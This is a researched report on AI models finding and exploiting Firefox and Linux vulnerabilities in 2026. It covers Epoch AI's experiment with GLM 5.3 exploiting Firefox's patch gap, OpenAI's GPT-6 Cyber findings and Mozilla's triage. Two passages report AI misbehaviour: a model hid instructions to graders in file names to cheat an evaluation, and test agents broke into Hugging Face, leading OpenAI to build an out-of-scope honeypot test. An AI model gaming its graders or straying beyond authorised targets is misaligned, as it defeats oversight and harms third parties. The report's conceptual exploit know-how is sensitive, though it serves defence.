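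Braun and Kerschbaumer warn against judging a browser's security by its CVE count, because vendors don't have to assign CVEs to vulnerabilities they find themselves. A vendor that fixed 100 such bugs without listing them would appear to have a safer product than one that listed all 100. A rising count can also be a good sign if it means the vendor is searching harder and removing old bugs.

The number of bugs fixed is a better guide to how much work Mozilla was doing. Between February and late October, Mozilla shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025, according to *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a post by Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley. Mozilla averaged about 21.5 fixes a month in 2025, so seven times that rate over nine months would be roughly 1,350. Subtracting the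 known figures for February, March and April leaves about 800 fixes for the next six months, or more than 130 a month. This rough estimate suggests that the pace fell well below April's 423 but stayed about twice as high as in February and March.

The new method probably made little difference to how Mozilla listed OpenAI's findings, because Mozilla had grouped only bugs that it found itself and had already given Anthropic's researchers 22 separate CVEs in February. But the change made OpenAI's 81 vulnerabilities easier to compare with the total for a release. The 77 entries for Firefox 158 are a reasonable comparison, although they cover a single two-week cycle. Four of the 58 entries for Firefox 154 could each stand for dozens of bugs, which makes that total a poor comparison.

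### How a public fix can reveal a flaw

Anyone can compare Firefox's public code before and after a change and see which lines differ. If the old version copies a picture's caption into a block of memory, and the new version first checks that the caption will fit, a careful reader can infer that long captions used to overrun the block. The reader would still have to work out how a web page could cause the overrun and whether an attacker could gain anything from it, which is usually much harder.

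In the first part of the patch gap, before the release, ordinary users have no update to install. After the release, people remain at risk until they install the update and restart the browser. Mozilla's faster schedule shortens the first part, but the length of the second still depends largely on users.

Attackers have exploited patch gaps for decades, but Antipov notes that this used to take great skill and speed. Anthropic tested how far Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, had removed that difficulty. Working on its own from 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built eight exploits that could run an attacker's code. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, even though Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code. The two sets of tasks were too different for a close comparison, but keeping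 the source private did not prevent this kind of attack. Outsiders do generally have to wait for Microsoft's finished update to study a fix, whereas Firefox's fixes are visible earlier.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, so few attackers could have used it. Anthropic's public models could also build exploits, though fewer, when the company turned off their safeguards. An outside attacker could not simply turn off those safeguards, because the models run on Anthropic's computers.

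### Mozilla's statement about GLM 5.3

That protection does not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. One such model is GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. When Z.ai announced it in August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

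In late October, Holley wrote about the patch gap on Mozilla's blog. According to Antipov's account of the post, Mozilla had found signs that GLM 5.3 could exploit some of the fixes for bugs that stronger models had found. This is a serious problem for a vendor that searches its own code with the best available models, because a weaker model may be able to use the published fixes to locate bugs it would never have found unaided.

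Mozilla cautiously limited its claim to "some" fixes, and Antipov mentions no number of successful exploits, no test method and no attacks on real users. Mozilla reported seeing signs of a capability. The danger to people who had not yet updated was an inference from that capability, but a reasonable one, since anyone can obtain both the model and the patches.

### Epoch AI's experiment

The research organisation Epoch AI published much more specific evidence at almost the same time. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3 attacked six recent versions of Firefox. They reported one of the flaws to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Mozilla may therefore have meant Epoch's results when it referred to signs, or it may have run its own tests.

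The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each Firefox version, they gave the model a copy of the browser, some simple tools and the information that was public on release day. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), they told it at the start to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version, and gave it no further help. Mozilla had described those fixes as ordinary improvements, but the model identified which ones mattered for security. It also selected which flaws to use and how to combine them.

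To succeed, the model had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. It did this against all six versions, from 156.0 to 158.0.1, which were current between 17 September and 26 October. An attacker could use the same ability to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep a person logged in to websites.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. The six successful attacks account for only about $6,000 of the more than $100,000 spent on the Firefox work, which included preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker might not need all the experiments, but one starting from nothing would probably pay more than $1,000 for the first success.

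The model needed more than a single published fix. In one attempt, it used an upcoming fix for a memory bug to gain read and write access to memory inside the browser, but Firefox's protections still blocked it from reaching the file. It had to diagnose crashes, abandon failed approaches and add several more stages before the attack worked. All the attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a separate, unpublished vulnerability. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, and Ament and colleagues expect the fix in Firefox 159 to make later attacks of this kind harder.

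The experiment is strong evidence that a freely available model could exploit Firefox's patch gap in September and October 2026. It does not show that the published fixes alone were enough to attack the latest versions, that the method still worked after Mozilla fixed the extra flaw, or that criminals were using the method. The researchers framed the task for GLM 5.3 as a security exercise, but they say their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

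The researchers also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. They do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable open model might succeed. They give the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, whose weights were due in early November.

Even on Mozilla's new schedule, an attacker who can build an exploit in two days could use it before Mozilla releases the fix. If a fix becomes public on a Wednesday and the exploit works by Friday, the attacker has four days before a dot release the next Tuesday, or 11 days if the fix has to wait for a major version the week after that. On the old four-week schedule, the attacker could have had 25 days. People who update late remain exposed for longer.

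### Mozilla's plan to separate its fixes

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to the main release faster, and not publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine. Mozilla was already taking similar steps. It was now checking code changes for new bugs, which its engineers had still been planning to do in May. According to Antipov, it had also decided to go back to keeping tests for fixed security bugs private until the patch was released.

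Mozilla's decision to withhold tests reversed its recent rule letting developers land most tests together with the patch. A strong model might not need the test, but withholding it could still slow a weaker model down, and a delay of a few days matters more when the next release is only a week away.

Mozilla's larger plan is to schedule fixes for different layers of protection so that their patch gaps do not overlap. A full attack usually needs both a bug in a content process and a sandbox escape, and if Mozilla published fixes for both in the same week, someone who studied the patches could get both parts. Mozilla might, for example, wait until most users had the fix for a page layout bug before publishing the fix for a sandbox escape.

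During the wait, anyone who already knows about the sandbox escape can keep using it. Holley wrote that Mozilla did not want the plan to slow down its fixes. Frequent releases should help, since they can shorten each patch gap and the wait for the next group of fixes. But browsers still need several days of testing before a release, and Mozilla would have to coordinate several development processes to make the plan work.

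Epoch's attacks also show a limit of the plan. Once the fixes are separated, an attacker would have to find the missing part of an attack independently, and Mozilla hopes its own AI searches will make such flaws scarce. But those searches had been running for months, and the unpublished vulnerability used in the attacks on the latest versions remained in Firefox until version 159. Mozilla had not said when the plan would begin when Antipov reported on it at the end of October.

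## Autumn 2026: OpenAI's search with GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI was reporting more Firefox bugs to Mozilla while Mozilla was working out how to stop attackers from learning from its fixes. OpenAI made its bug-finding work public on Thursday 5 November, when it launched GPT-6 Cyber. It presented the Firefox findings as an example of what the model could do, together with a much larger set of Linux findings that it had published a day earlier.

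### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI said its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity, and to show that 30 known issues were more severe than previously reported. According to InternetUA, the team gave Mozilla's engineers evidence that the model had generated, tests that reproduced the bugs, and proposed fixes. Mozilla began landing fixes soon after it received the reports, according to Bot Mutiny.

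The announcement therefore covers 111 issues, but only 81 are discoveries, and Mozilla's high rating applies only to those 81. Any one of the other 30 could have risen in severity from low to moderate and still fit OpenAI's description.

Accounts of the launch differ in how much of the work they attribute to the model. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, writes that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find the flaws, whereas Bot Mutiny writes that the model produced the evidence and tests. Both could be true if people chose which code to search and reviewed the results, while the model read the code and wrote the tests. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) calls the Linux work "autonomous" but not the Firefox work.

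The figure of 81 also excludes any new bugs that Mozilla rated moderate or low. About 65% of the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's February reports and in Mozilla's April search with Mythos Preview were rated high. At the same rate, 81 high-severity bugs would imply about 125 vulnerabilities in all, though this is only an illustration because OpenAI's researchers may have held back minor bugs. A fair comparison would set the 81 against the 14 high-severity bugs from February or the 180 from April, not the totals of 22 and 271, which cover all severities.

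### What evidence, tests and fixes add to a report

A model might report that Firefox keeps using a block of audio data after releasing it if a web page removes the player at the wrong moment. Without evidence, that report could be another false alarm like those that made Mozilla's early AI audits impractical.

Evidence shows what happened when Firefox ran. For the audio bug, it might be the output of a memory-checking tool, showing which line of code released the data and which line used it afterwards. A triager can then see which component has the bug and which engineers should fix it. Mozilla rates memory-safety bugs largely on this kind of output, so good evidence also makes the severity much easier to settle.

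An engineer runs the reproducible test before writing the patch to confirm the bug, and again afterwards to check that the error has gone. The test might be a small web page. Testers can run it once more on ESR. It can also help identify duplicates, because if a fix for another bug stops the test from triggering the error, the two reports probably describe the same mistake.

The test is also the part of the report that requires the least trust in the model. If a web page makes Firefox misuse memory on Mozilla's own computers, Mozilla can confirm the bug without relying on the model's description. The Hacker News describes an incident on 3 July in which an OpenAI research model tried to cheat on an evaluation by hiding instructions to the graders in file names. Two of the three AI graders gave it full marks. That was a different model doing a different task, but the incident is a good reason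 not to rely on one model's assessment of another's work.

A test can still give a false positive if it depends on conditions an attacker could not create. Most of the few false positives in Mozilla's own pipeline came from such tests. An engineer therefore has to check the test's conditions as well as its result.

A proposed fix shows where the reporter thinks the mistake is. In the audio example, the easiest fix is to check that the data still exists just before the line where the error occurred. The test would then pass, but other parts of the player might still use the released data, which could leave a vulnerability in place. A better fix might keep the data in memory until every part of the player has finished with it. Choosing between them takes knowledge of the component. A proposed fix can save time even if Mozilla doesn't adopt it. In February, Mozilla's engineers wrote their own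 patches even though Anthropic had supplied candidates.

### Why re-rating known bugs matters

The 30 re-rated issues have attracted less attention than the 81 discoveries, but a known bug that is rated too low can also be dangerous. If it seems to cause only a harmless crash, it may go unfixed for months while developers do more urgent work.

Under Mozilla's definitions, a bug that would otherwise be rated high is rated moderate if the victim has to do something unusual. For example, a memory bug might occur only if the user opens the print preview and changes the paper size twice. If a model finds a way for a page's own script to cause the same error without any action by the user, the rating should go from moderate to high. A bug rated low because it only crashes a tab could also rise if someone showed that it overwrites memory before the crash.

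OpenAI's work could be particularly useful here because Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to judge how serious a bug is. Mozilla can therefore underrate a bug when the first test case happens to show only a mild symptom. Finding out what else the bug can do takes more investigation, and a model can do that for many old bugs while using little of engineers' time.

Attackers can do the same. If Mozilla's staff had filed some of the 30 as ordinary bugs rather than security-sensitive ones, anyone could have read them in Bugzilla and looked for a more dangerous way to trigger them. Re-rating such a bug would be more urgent than reporting a new one that no outsider knew about. It is not known how many of the 30 had public entries.

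It is also unclear how OpenAI came to examine these bugs. Its researchers may have started from a list of known bugs and asked the model to test each one. Or the model may have found the bugs independently, and Mozilla may have recognised them as duplicates that came with stronger evidence than the original reports. In that case, at least 30 of OpenAI's reports would have overlapped with what Mozilla already knew.

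### How GPT-6 Cyber differs from GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model that OpenAI launched in September. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find flaws and confirm that attackers could use them, while keeping to the targets a researcher has approved. It was OpenAI's fourth security model of 2026, after releases in April, June and August.

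According to Shao, OpenAI trains these models both to improve their security skills and to make them refuse less often. General-purpose models often refuse to help researchers test a server's defences, because the test may involve breaking into the server, as a criminal would. In an earlier post about its security programme, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Cyber, the August model, answering a request for a tool to bypass the protection of browser data on a Mac. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused the same request, even with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders.

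This makes some of OpenAI's test results hard to interpret. RemoteExploitBench, one of these tests, uses vulnerabilities in three widely used server programs: GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins. InternetUA reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra, with the access given to defenders, refused them all. That difference reflects the limits OpenAI has set for each model and doesn't measure their relative skill. The gap was much smaller on a test of attacking web applications without seeing their source code, which both models attempted. GPT-6 Cyber scored 40.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 32%.

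OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most security tasks. But *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security lab, found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Searching a browser for vulnerabilities can be such a task, since an agent may have to read several files, write a test case, and revise it many times. Neither Riley nor Shao reports a trial of both models on Firefox, however, so Astra might have found many of the same 81 bugs if it had not refused requests.

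The most commonly reported score in coverage of the launch is from ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives a model a known vulnerability and tests whether it can write a working exploit. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, up by about half from GPT-5.6 Cyber's 32.1% three months earlier. The benchmark does not measure how well a model finds new vulnerabilities. It is more relevant to the 30 re-rated bugs, where the task was to show how much harm a known flaw could do.

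### Keeping the model within its target

In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to complete a task. This gave OpenAI a reason to train GPT-6 Cyber to respect limits. For the model's launch, OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot that draws on the incident. It gives the model a hard assignment and surrounds the assignment with supporting services that are deliberately easy to break into. If the model attacks any of them, it has gone out of scope.

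In a test designed to tempt models to leave their targets, GPT-6 Cyber went out of scope in 0.07% of runs (about one in 1,400) without any safety instructions, compared with 5.51% (about one in 18) for GPT-5.6 Cyber. With the instructions OpenAI uses in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber never went out of scope. A search that starts many thousands of agents could still produce a few violations at the 0.07% rate, and an observed rate of zero does not prove that the true rate is zero.

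The danger is probably smaller when a model searches Firefox than when it tests a company's live network. Firefox's source code is public, so agents can attack a private copy of the browser on a disposable machine and should not need to touch anyone else's systems. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident were also working in test environments, so using a disposable machine helps only if the agents stay inside it.

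### The "Critical" rating and who gets access

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its Preparedness Framework, which classifies dangerous capabilities. It had given GPT-6 Astra the same rating in September, and had rated GPT-5.6 Cyber one level lower, at "High". Mozilla also uses the words "critical" and "high", but to rate the severity of individual flaws in Firefox, whereas OpenAI's ratings describe what a model could do to computer systems in general. A model that OpenAI rates "Critical" can therefore find bugs that Mozilla rates low.

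A model with the top rating can still fail to break into some targets. According to Riley, neither GPT-6 Cyber nor Astra got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of customers in Daybreak Red, its most restricted access programme for vetted security researchers. Customers can use the model through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or connect their own software to it. By default, requests from that software must come from approved networks. OpenAI planned to extend access to all Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks and to create a separate group within the programme for people who defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI also has a less restricted programme, Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating incidents.

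The limits make it harder for criminals to run the same search, but they also prevent most independent researchers from checking how readily the model finds bugs in Firefox. OpenAI was opening Daybreak Blue to more individual researchers, who would use Astra. The Hacker News reports that from 29 November, OpenAI planned to use content from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if the user had turned off the general setting for this. If someone used such an account to study an unpatched Firefox bug, OpenAI might therefore train a later model on the details.

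OpenAI's competitors have similar schemes. In September, Google offered its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first, and a week later Anthropic reorganised its own programme into three levels of access. Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, almost double the 2025 figure. OpenAI had also just hired a chief revenue officer with a background in selling security software. Finding vulnerabilities in a well-known browser with a reputation for careful engineering is good advertising for a security model, so OpenAI has a reason to publicise its successes with Firefox. Mozilla's ratings are useful partly because Mozilla was not selling the model.

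### What is known about the Firefox search

Riley calls the Firefox work "an early research campaign", and Shao says researchers used the model for it. Neither describes the harness or says how many agents the researchers used, which parts of the browser they searched, or how they divided the work with the model. Riley and Shao also don't say how long the work took, what it cost, how many reports Mozilla rejected, or when OpenAI first contacted Mozilla.

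Mozilla's experience earlier in the year showed that results depend on the harness as well as the model. If OpenAI built special tools for Firefox, another team with GPT-6 Cyber might find far fewer bugs at first. The amount of human help also matters, because an expert who knows where browsers tend to fail can save a model a lot of fruitless searching.

The number of rejected reports would indicate how much work the search created for Mozilla. If OpenAI sent 900 reports and Mozilla accepted 81 as new high-severity bugs, Mozilla's engineers had to sort through ten times as many as if OpenAI had sent 90. The tests that came with the reports should have made bad ones quick to dismiss, but checking hundreds would still have taken time.

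Knowing which parts of Firefox OpenAI searched would help in judging how many bugs are left. If the agents went through the whole browser several times and found 81, the model may have little more to find. If they covered only a few components, it could find many more elsewhere. Riley's word "early" suggests OpenAI did not consider the search complete.

Bot Mutiny cites a report by Crypto Briefing that Mozilla credited OpenAI in its advisory for Firefox 159, which came out on 27 October, so at least some of OpenAI's reports must have reached Mozilla before then. It is less clear when the search began. Mozilla had already credited Amy Burnett of OpenAI with five bugs in August. OpenAI could have been using an early version of GPT-6 Cyber by then, since companies test models internally before releasing them, but those bugs could equally have come from an older model or from Burnett's own work.

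The accounts of the Firefox search name only GPT-6 Cyber, but other models may also have contributed. A harness can easily use one model to choose files and another to examine them. In a separate example from the launch, GPT-6 Cyber helped develop and check exploits for a critical flaw in Brotli, a compression library used by Node.js and other software. InternetUA says that it worked with other OpenAI models on those exploits.

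### The search of Linux

OpenAI has published much more about its search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs many of the world's servers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, dated 4 November, describes an autonomous pipeline that finds vulnerabilities, checks them, tries to exploit them and writes patches. The pipeline looked for local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account on a computer gain "root" privileges, the highest level of control.

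The pipeline has four stages. In the first, two kinds of agents, called scouts and analysts, search for vulnerabilities. The second stage checks the candidates, the third assesses whether an attacker could use them, and the fourth generates patches. Mozilla's own pipeline follows much the same order but normally leaves out the exploits.

GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol had built 166 in a July study with the same harness. The shared harness makes this a better test of the model than Mozilla's results from February to April, when Mozilla was changing its model, harness and staffing at once. The more than fivefold increase suggests that the newer model was much better at building exploits, although differences in spending or Linux version could account for some of it.

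According to Shao, 588 of the 948 exploited flaws were previously unknown. The other 360 were already known, though the exploits for them may have been new. This roughly matches Fadilpašić (2026). *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public. InternetUA says OpenAI sent 304 critical findings to Linux's developers, with proposed fixes.

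The run cost $1.2 million in model usage. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts this at roughly $1,280 per vulnerability. The cost is about $2,040 per flaw counting only the 588 new ones, and about $700 counting all 1,724 that the model reproduced.

### Why the Linux figures do not carry over to Firefox

The two searches produced different kinds of results, as the table shows. "Not given" means that neither Riley nor Shao reports the figure.

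| | Firefox | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Main figure | 81 | 948 |
| What it counts | New vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high | Vulnerabilities for which the model built a working exploit |
| Previously unknown | All 81 | 588 of the 948 |
| Already known | 30 more, re-rated as more severe | 360 of the 948 |
| Scale of the search | "Early research campaign" | One run of an autonomous pipeline |
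| Cost of using the model | Not given | $1.2 million |

The main figure for Linux is about 12 times the one for Firefox, but the two are not comparable counts of serious flaws. OpenAI counted exploits for Linux and used Mozilla's ratings for Firefox, and the Linux run may have been far larger. The attacks also differ, because someone who uses a local privilege escalation can already run programs on the computer, while a malicious web page starts inside Firefox's sandbox and usually needs a chain of bugs to reach that level of access.

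The Linux pipeline also had an unusually clear goal, which was to turn an ordinary account into root. Software can check, without a person's help, whether an exploit has done this. Some Firefox bugs, such as same-origin bypasses, have no such test, so the fully automatic search of Linux is weak evidence that OpenAI's researchers let the model search Firefox without human help.

GPT-6 Cyber's 55% success rate at exploiting Linux vulnerabilities also can't be used to estimate that about 45 of the 81 Firefox flaws are exploitable, because a browser exploit has to defeat the sandbox and other defences. The model failed to build exploits for 776 of the Linux vulnerabilities it reproduced, which does support the general point that many real flaws are hard to exploit.

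At the Linux price of $1,280 per bug, finding the 81 Firefox bugs would have cost about $104,000, though the actual cost could have been higher or lower. The Linux price includes attempts to write exploits, which Mozilla does not require for a high rating, so a Firefox bug could have cost less. But Mozilla had been searching Firefox with AI since February and had already removed hundreds of bugs, so each remaining one may have taken more work to find. Neither figure includes the salaries of OpenAI's researchers or the time Mozilla's engineers spent on the reports.

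## Mozilla's triage and patches, from 27 October 2026

Mozilla had fixed dozens of bugs that OpenAI had reported before OpenAI announced its search on 5 November. The security advisory for Firefox 159, which Mozilla released on 27 October, has 167 entries. News Wire's *Firefox 159 scroll-driven animations and 167 security fixes* (2026) counts 41 entries that Mozilla credits to OpenAI's staff or to Codex Security, an OpenAI tool. The advisory has no field that identifies the 81 bugs, so any estimate of how many of them Mozilla has fixed depends on comparing credits, severity ratings and dates.

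### The releases from mid-October to mid-November

| Date | Firefox version | Entries in the advisory | Matching ESR versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October | 158 | 77 | 153.5 and 115.43 |
| 27 October | 159 | 167 (108 high, 52 moderate, 7 low) | 153.6 and 115.44 |
| 3 November | 159.0.1 | 1 (high) | None listed |
| 17 November | 160.0.1 | 2 (both high) | None listed |

Firefox 160 was due on 10 November, according to OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026). Any credits to OpenAI in that version would add to the figures below.

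The advisory for Firefox 159 has 167 entries, compared with 77 for Firefox 158, though both versions followed a two-week cycle. News Wire attributes the length partly to Mozilla's new practice of giving each bug its own CVE, but Mozilla had already adopted that practice for Firefox 158. OpenAI's reports account for only part of the increase, since the Firefox 159 advisory would still have 126 entries without the 41 that credit OpenAI.

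Most of the 167 vulnerabilities are memory-safety bugs, which OpenNET notes could let an attacker run code when someone opens a malicious page. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) highlights three high-severity sandbox escapes, in the code for page navigation, forms and networking. Mozilla therefore released fixes on the same day for both halves of a typical full attack, running code and escaping the sandbox. Its plan to schedule fixes for different layers of protection at different times was evidently not yet fully in effect.

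ESR users needed the same fixes wherever the older code contained the same bugs. The 115 branch, from 2023, still matters to people with old computers because Firefox 159 does not run on Windows 8.1 or earlier. A bug introduced in the autumn would not be in either ESR branch.

Thunderbird, Mozilla's email program, shares much of Firefox's code. CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans les produits Mozilla* (2026), a notice from the French government's computer emergency team, lists Thunderbird 158 and 153.5 as the updates to install alongside Firefox 158. Some bugs fixed in Firefox 159 also affected Thunderbird, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-118007* (2026). Thunderbird does not run scripts in the emails it displays, so an attacker would have trouble triggering a JavaScript bug by sending an email.

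The two smaller releases add nothing to OpenAI's total, because Mozilla credits itself with the one bug fixed in Firefox 159.0.1 and both bugs fixed in Firefox 160.0.1. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159.0.1* (2026) describes the first bug as incorrect boundary conditions in the code that arranges blocks and lines of text on a page. CERT-FR's *Vulnérabilité dans Mozilla Firefox* (2026) lists the risk from this bug as unspecified, since Mozilla gives the type of mistake and its location but not what an attacker could do with it.

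### Which entries credit OpenAI

The figure of 41 credits is somewhat uncertain because it is News Wire's own count, and News Wire is a New Zealand site that describes itself as AI-powered. But the site's severity totals for Firefox 159 match Security NEXT's, and a Brazilian report from the same week also puts OpenAI's share in the dozens. An error of two or three would barely change the comparison with the 81 vulnerabilities.

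News Wire does not report how many of the 41 entries credit a person and how many credit Codex Security, or break them down by severity or component. A credit to Codex Security doesn't show which model the tool was running, so OpenAI may have found some of the 41 bugs without GPT-6 Cyber.

Some other credit lines give more detail. On the day Firefox 159 came out, Google released a Chrome update with 52 security fixes, including four for bugs it rated critical. Google credited all four to the researcher Xinyang Ge, and for two it also named Ge's employer, Anthropic, and said Claude had assisted. Mozilla had named Claude in the same way in February.

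Mozilla was already crediting OpenAI with bug reports two weeks before Firefox 159. Six of the first 20 entries in its advisory for Firefox 158 credit Amy Burnett of OpenAI, and all six are rated high severity. Burnett had also reported the five bugs credited to OpenAI in August.

| Part of Firefox | Type of mistake | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript engine | Incorrect boundary conditions | 2 |
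| JavaScript engine's JIT compiler | Incorrect boundary conditions | 1 |
| JavaScript engine's JIT compiler | Miscompilation | 1 |
| WebAssembly | Miscompilation | 1 |
| Layout of text and fonts | Integer overflow | 1 |

A just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates a page's scripts into fast machine code while the page is running. Part of the speed comes from omitting checks that seem unnecessary. For example, if a script reads a list of ten prices in a loop, and the compiler's analysis indicates that the loop always stops at the tenth price, the compiler can omit the check for the end of the list. If that analysis is wrong, the machine code can read or overwrite whatever lies in memory after the tenth price. This error is a miscompilation, and it is hard to spot because the script itself may contain no mistake.

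An integer overflow happens when a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it and wraps around to a small one, like a car's odometer passing 999,999. If Firefox used the wrapped number to calculate how much memory a piece of text needed, it would allocate too little.

Nine of the 11 bugs credited to Burnett in August and in these October entries are in the JavaScript engine or WebAssembly. None of the six October titles mentions a sandbox escape. Mozilla credits itself with nine of the same 20 entries, and four of them are sandbox escapes. This fits Mozilla's own AI search, which began with sandbox escapes. Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that AI analysis covered that area much more thoroughly than fuzzing did.

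If the 81 vulnerabilities resemble Burnett's 11, most would not help an attacker escape the sandbox. But the 11 may not be typical, since a researcher who specialises in JavaScript engines could have reported them as part of separate work. They are also weak evidence of how severe OpenAI's other reports are, because Mozilla lists the most serious bugs in a release first.

### The claim that OpenAI's AI found all 167 bugs

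A Brazilian technology site published TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) two days after the release. The headline credits OpenAI's AI with finding all 167 flaws, but the article credits it with only "dozens". By News Wire's count, three quarters of the entries credit someone else.

OpenAI's later announcement doesn't support the headline either. OpenAI reported 81 new high-severity bugs, but Firefox 159 alone had 108 high-severity entries. At least one of the other bugs fixed that day came from Epoch AI's experiment with GLM 5.3.

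TecStudio also writes that OpenAI's tools helped Mozilla's team scan the code. The credits and OpenAI's account suggest that OpenAI's researchers searched the code themselves and reported the results to Mozilla as outsiders. The article also presents the bug-hunting as an extension of a partnership behind Firefox's recent AI features, such as watching a page for price changes and filling in forms. Those two features use Qwen, a Chinese model, and Google's Gemini, according to Mozilla's announcement of them, quoted by News Wire.

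### Comparing the credits with the 81

The 81 bugs would normally account for at most 75% of the 108 high-severity entries for Firefox 159. They would reach that share if Mozilla had fixed all of them in that release and given each its own CVE. The share would be lower if one CVE covered several bugs.

Judging by the credits, the true share seems to have been much lower. Even if all 41 entries credited to OpenAI were rated high and belonged to the 81, they would make up only 38% of the high-severity entries. If all 81 bugs were fixed in Firefox 159, Mozilla must have grouped many of them under shared CVEs or credited them to someone other than OpenAI.

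The number of the 81 vulnerabilities that the October credits could cover depends on how many of the 41 entries were rated high. The table adds the six from Firefox 158 and assumes that every high-severity entry credited to OpenAI is one of the 81.

| Assumption about the 41 entries in Firefox 159 | Rated high in 159 | With the six from 158 | Left over from 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are rated high | 41 | 47 | 34 |
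| 65% are rated high, as in the whole release | About 27 | About 33 | About 48 |
| None is rated high | 0 | 6 | 75 |

The last row is very unlikely, although it is arithmetically possible because Firefox 159 had 59 moderate and low entries. OpenAI had 81 high-severity findings to report in all, and about two thirds of the bugs from other AI searches of Firefox were also rated high. A range of roughly 33 to 47, or about 40% to 60% of the 81, is more plausible.

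Mozilla may have fixed some of the missing bugs in Firefox 155, 156 or 157, or credited more than six to OpenAI in Firefox 158. It may have left others for Firefox 160 or later. If OpenAI's agents searched Firefox's development code, they may also have found bugs that had never been in a released version. Mozilla leaves such bugs out of its advisories, so CVEs for them will never appear.

Credit lines can omit OpenAI's work on a bug. For example, OpenAI might report that one function in the text layout code reserves too little memory, and a Mozilla engineer fixing it might find the same mistake in a neighbouring function. Mozilla could then credit the second bug to itself even if OpenAI's agents had also noticed it. For the 30 known issues that OpenAI showed to be more severe, Mozilla might credit whoever reported them first.

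The estimate could also be too high. Some of the 47 entries may be bugs that OpenAI's staff found with an older model, with Codex Security or by hand, and these would not count towards the 81. The six from Firefox 158 are the most doubtful, because Burnett was already reporting bugs in the same parts of the browser in the summer.

### How Mozilla handled the reports

Most of what is known about Mozilla's work on this batch comes from OpenAI, which says Mozilla rated 81 bugs high. If so, Mozilla's staff had triaged them, and they would normally confirm a bug before rating it. The description "previously unknown" also implies that someone had compared the reports with bugs Mozilla was already tracking. This would have been a lot of work, because Mozilla's own agents had been searching the same code since February.

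Mozilla's advisories give the outcome of this work but do not describe it. The Firefox security team published its quarterly newsletter on 2 November, between the release of Firefox 159 and OpenAI's announcement. Braun and Kerschbaumer do not discuss OpenAI's reports in the newsletter, possibly only because the work fell outside the period it covers, July to September. Neither the newsletter nor the advisories give the number of reports Mozilla rejected, the number that were duplicates, or the number of engineers who worked on the reports.

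They also don't say whether Mozilla used the fixes that OpenAI proposed. Mozilla's engineers wrote their own in February, and would have had good reason to do so again for some of the JavaScript bugs. The simplest way to fix a miscompilation is often to switch off the optimisation that caused it. That would make the browser safe, but might make some pages noticeably slower. A better patch would correct the faulty analysis and keep the speed, but writing it requires someone who knows the compiler well.

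Bug numbers follow the order of filing, so they give some independent evidence of when the reports arrived. The first two of Burnett's six bugs in Firefox 158 are numbered 2073267 and 2073269, and the other four fall between 2074160 and 2074171. OpenAI therefore seems to have sent its reports in bursts. Mozilla released the fixes for both bursts together.

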